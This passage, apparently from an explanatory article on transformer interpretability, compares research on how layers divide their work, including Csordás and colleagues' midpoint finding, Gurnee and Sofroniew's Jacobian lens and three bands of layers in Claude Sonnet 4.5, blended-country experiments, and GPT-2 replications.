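Layers in the second half of the network affected the current prediction about as much as earlier layers did, but they had little effect on one another. Apart from a few layers at the very top, they also barely affected the computation at later positions. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the first half gathers and combines information, while the second half refines the current prediction.

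The architecture accounts for part of this difference. What Layer 60 adds can reach later positions only through attention in Layers 61 to 79, and what Layer 79 adds can't reach them at all. A layer's influence on later positions must therefore decline towards the top. But each step up removes only one layer of attention, so this doesn't explain a marked change near the middle.

The text was also fixed, which removed the main way that late layers affect what follows. When a model generates text, its late layers help choose each token, which is available to every later position.

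Other measurements changed at about the same depth. Each layer's addition became much smaller relative to the stream, especially the additions from attention. In much of the first half, the additions tended to point against the stream, which suggests that the layers were erasing information. In the second half, they tended to point along it, strengthening what was already there. Csordás and colleagues caution that superposition makes these directions harder to interpret. The logit lens's predictions also began to approach the model's final prediction around the midpoint.

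Evidence from a newer model conflicts with the idea that the second half only refines a prediction. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 the problem "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =". The intermediate results are 21 and 42, and the answer is 49. To replace 21 with another number, they computed the model's average state for each number and added the difference between the two averages to the residual stream at one layer. This flipped the answer only when they did it at about 71% of the model's depth. Replacing 42 worked at about 79%, and replacing 49 worked only in the last few layers.

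So the second half of Opus 4.5 carried out several steps, each building on the last. Csordás and colleagues had looked for this in Llama 3.1 8B and found that later steps of a calculation did not use deeper layers. Both findings may be right, since the two models differ greatly in ability. If so, the division at the midpoint may describe how some models use their depth rather than a limit on what late layers can do.

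### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues' main tool is the Jacobian lens. It works like the logit lens, but first corrects for how the later layers transform the stream. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here, each entry gives the change in one coordinate of the final stream per unit of a very small change in one coordinate of the stream at an earlier layer. For layer ℓ, the researchers average these matrices:

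J(ℓ) = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

The average covers every position t, every position t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts. To read a state h at that layer, they compute

Jacobian lens = softmax(U · norm(J(ℓ)h))

where U is the unembedding and norm is the model's final normalisation. If J(ℓ) is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. By contrast, training fits the tuned lens to the model's next-token prediction.

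Suppose the stream has two dimensions, and a middle layer represents "Mars" along the first axis while the unembedding represents it along the second. If adding 0.01 along the first axis at that layer moves the final stream by 0.008 along the second on average, the matching entry of J(ℓ) is 0.8. If the other entries are zero, J(ℓ) turns (3, 0) into (0, 2.4), which the unembedding decodes as "Mars". The logit lens would apply the unembedding directly to (3, 0) and return whichever token the unembedding represents along the first axis.

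Because the average includes later positions, the lens picks out words that a state tends to make the model say at some point, not just as the next word. On one question, the model had to identify Mars to answer "red". In successively deeper layers, the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the model's depth onwards.

### Three bands of layers

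The researchers applied the lens mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and divided its layers into three bands. They sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and renumbered them from 0 to 100, so "layer 38" means 38% of the way through the model. The samples are about four points apart, so the boundaries between bands are precise to about four points at best.

In the early "sensory" band, which ends near 38, the lens mostly gives noise. In the middle "workspace" band, it tends to give words for what the model is working on, whether or not those words appear in the text. In the late "motor" band, which starts near 92, it gives the next token.

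The contrast is clear in a test where Sonnet was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the token "ook" in "crookedly", the lens gave "orange" over a range of middle layers, then switched in the final layers to "edly", the next piece of the word. This fits the idea that late layers shift to the particular token the model must write. But Sonnet was copying a word from its prompt, not spelling out one it had come up with itself.

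Four measurements of the lens support the two boundaries.

| Measurement | Early layers | Middle layers | Last layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at predicting the model's next token | Near zero | Rises slowly | Jumps |
| Excess kurtosis, or how far a few tokens' scores stand out | Near zero | High | Falls |
| How often the top word persists across nearby positions | Near chance | High | Falls towards chance |
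| Share of the stream's dimensions that the lens's token directions span | Small | Large | Larger still |

The researchers also used CKA to compare the lens's token directions between layers, and found an early, a middle and a late block of layers. They note that the change between blocks is more gradual in some models, and that sampling only 25 layers makes it look sharper than it is.

The method itself partly causes the jump in accuracy at the end, because J(ℓ) approaches the identity matrix near the last layer and the lens must eventually give the next token. Only the depth at which this happens is informative. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that they placed the late boundary somewhat after the fact and have no principled definition that separates the middle band's contents from preparation for output.

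### Mixing two countries in one token

All four measurements come from the lens, so the early boundary could be a property of the lens and not of the model. The researchers therefore looked for it in another way. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of two countries' embeddings:

e = (1 − α)e_B + αe_A

At α = 0 the input is purely country B, and at α = 1 it is purely country A. They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, and recorded the stream at the blended token in every sampled layer. For each layer, they measured how far the state h had moved from its value for B towards its value for A:

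share(α) = (h(α) − h(0)) · (h(1) − h(0)) / |h(1) − h(0)|²

The share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A, and calculating it doesn't involve the lens.

In the early layers, the share rose smoothly with α, so a blend of 60% France and 40% Japan would produce a state roughly 60% of the way towards France. From about layer 38 onwards, the state stayed close to one country until α reached a threshold, then switched to the other. At the most ambiguous blend, which country the state ended up close to depended on the sentence, but by the middle of the workspace band few states were still halfway between the two.

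This is the best evidence for the first boundary because it shows a change at a similar depth by a different method. The change was spread over roughly a fifth of the model, though. The researchers measured how much α had to increase to move the share from 0.1 to 0.9, which would be 0.8 in a layer that simply reflected the blend. The required increase fell steeply between about layers 21 and 42.

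A sharp switch also doesn't require a new kind of layer. If every layer squares the odds in favour of the stronger country, a share of 0.6 becomes 0.69, 0.84 and then 0.96 over three layers. Models aren't trained on blended embeddings either, so the experiment may show how the network handles strange inputs more than how it processes ordinary words.

### Whether the lens fails in the early layers

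Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that early layers may hold content that the model could put into words but that their lens can't detect. An early layer affects the output through many more nonlinear steps than a later one, so its effect may vary more between prompts. If a push in some direction makes "Mars" more likely in half the prompts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, the average effect is zero, even though the push has an effect in every prompt. The lens's token directions in early layers span few dimensions, which could be a sign of this problem, because the lens can't easily distinguish tokens whose directions are so close together.

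The lens can still read some information in those layers. When the input was a single unblended country, the country's name began to appear among the lens's top tokens after only a few layers. But the name of the current token is probably the easiest thing to read at that depth, so this doesn't show that the lens would detect more abstract content.

The tuned lens does no better there. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, its matrix was effectively the identity. When the researchers removed its constant term, its predictions became almost the same as the logit lens's, so its advantage came from a term that doesn't depend on the input. This strengthens the suspicion that early guesses such as "the" come from the lens rather than the model, though the studies that reported those guesses used other models.

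An independent replication on GPT-2 found that the Jacobian lens was worse than the logit lens at ranking the model's own next token highly. It did worse at all 11 layers tested in the smallest GPT-2 and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. Fitting it on five times as much text made no real difference.

But a lens that gives "Mars" when the model is about to write "red" fails this test, even if the model is using the idea of Mars, which is what the lens is meant to detect. In the original experiments on Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens was also the worst of the three at matching the next-token prediction. The researchers instead used six sets of prompts in which the model had to work out a known word that was in neither the question nor the answer. The Jacobian lens found that word more reliably than the other two lenses on all six sets. On questions with several steps, removing the Jacobian lens's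 direction for the word also changed the output about twice as much as removing the other lenses' directions.

The replication also tested how well each lens predicted the tokens one to five places further on, and the Jacobian lens did worse again. This result is more serious because the lens averages over effects on later tokens. Still, it isn't a fair test, because a model may never write the intermediate word. A fair test would need questions that GPT-2 can answer only by working out an unstated word, and such a small model may not be able to answer many. A separate replication on the much larger Qwen 3.6 27B broadly supported the original findings. The GPT-2 results therefore leave open whether small models have the three bands, but they don't undermine the case that Sonnet does.

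### Two, three or four stages

The proposals give the same order of events but place the boundaries between stages differently. The table combines these boundaries and separates measurements of an undisturbed model from interventions, which change something inside the network.

| Boundary, by depth | Change in undisturbed models | Evidence from interventions |
|---|---|---|
| After the first layer | None that marks a clear line | Deleting or swapping the first layer ruins the model |
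| After words are joined | Attention gradually becomes less local | Patching shows when the last piece has the information it needs |
| About 38% | The Jacobian lens starts to give relevant words | States for blended inputs settle on one country |
| About 50% | Prediction neurons appear, and the logit lens approaches the output | Skipping later layers barely affects later positions |
| About 90% | Suppression neurons take over, and the Jacobian lens gives the next token | Swapping the last two layers ruins some models |

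The midpoint has the most direct support, because Csordás and colleagues changed the layers themselves and measured different effects on the two sides. Blending inputs is a weaker intervention because it changes only what enters the network. It shows where the network's response changes, but doesn't test what the layers on either side do. The boundary near 90% has the least support. Two studies place it at a similar depth using different measurements, but damage from swapping the last layer shows only that this layer matters, not that a separate stage begins several layers earlier.

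The three-band account has no boundary at the midpoint, but some of the experiments behind it suggest one. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model a sentence that implied France by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked it to name either the country described or a country not described. When they removed the lens's direction for the implied country between layers 38 and 54, the model could still name that country when asked to, but when asked for a different one, it gave the implied country about five times as often as before. Removing the direction between layers 75 and 92 made the model less likely to name the implied country under either instruction.

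The first part of the middle band therefore seems to hold a concept that the model can use in different ways, while the last part prepares it for output. The attention heads that specialise in copying such concepts between positions are also concentrated in the first half of the band. This agrees with the finding that, in Llama, layers past the midpoint contribute little to later tokens.

With that extra division, the three bands match the four stages closely but not exactly. In Llama 2 7B, even words split into six tokens have most of the necessary information by Layer 6 of 32, well before the sensory band ends at 38% of the depth. That band must therefore include more than joining tokens, and part of what Lad and colleagues call feature engineering would fall inside it.

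Detokenization may also not end at a fixed percentage of a model's depth. When Csordás and colleagues fitted linear maps between the layers of a shallow and a deep Qwen model, layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers. Word assembly in Pythia doesn't seem to spread out this way. Two-piece words reached the 80% mark at Layer 3 in all three model sizes that Busigin and Pinter tested, which is a quarter of the way through the 16-layer model but an eighth of the way through the 32-layer one.
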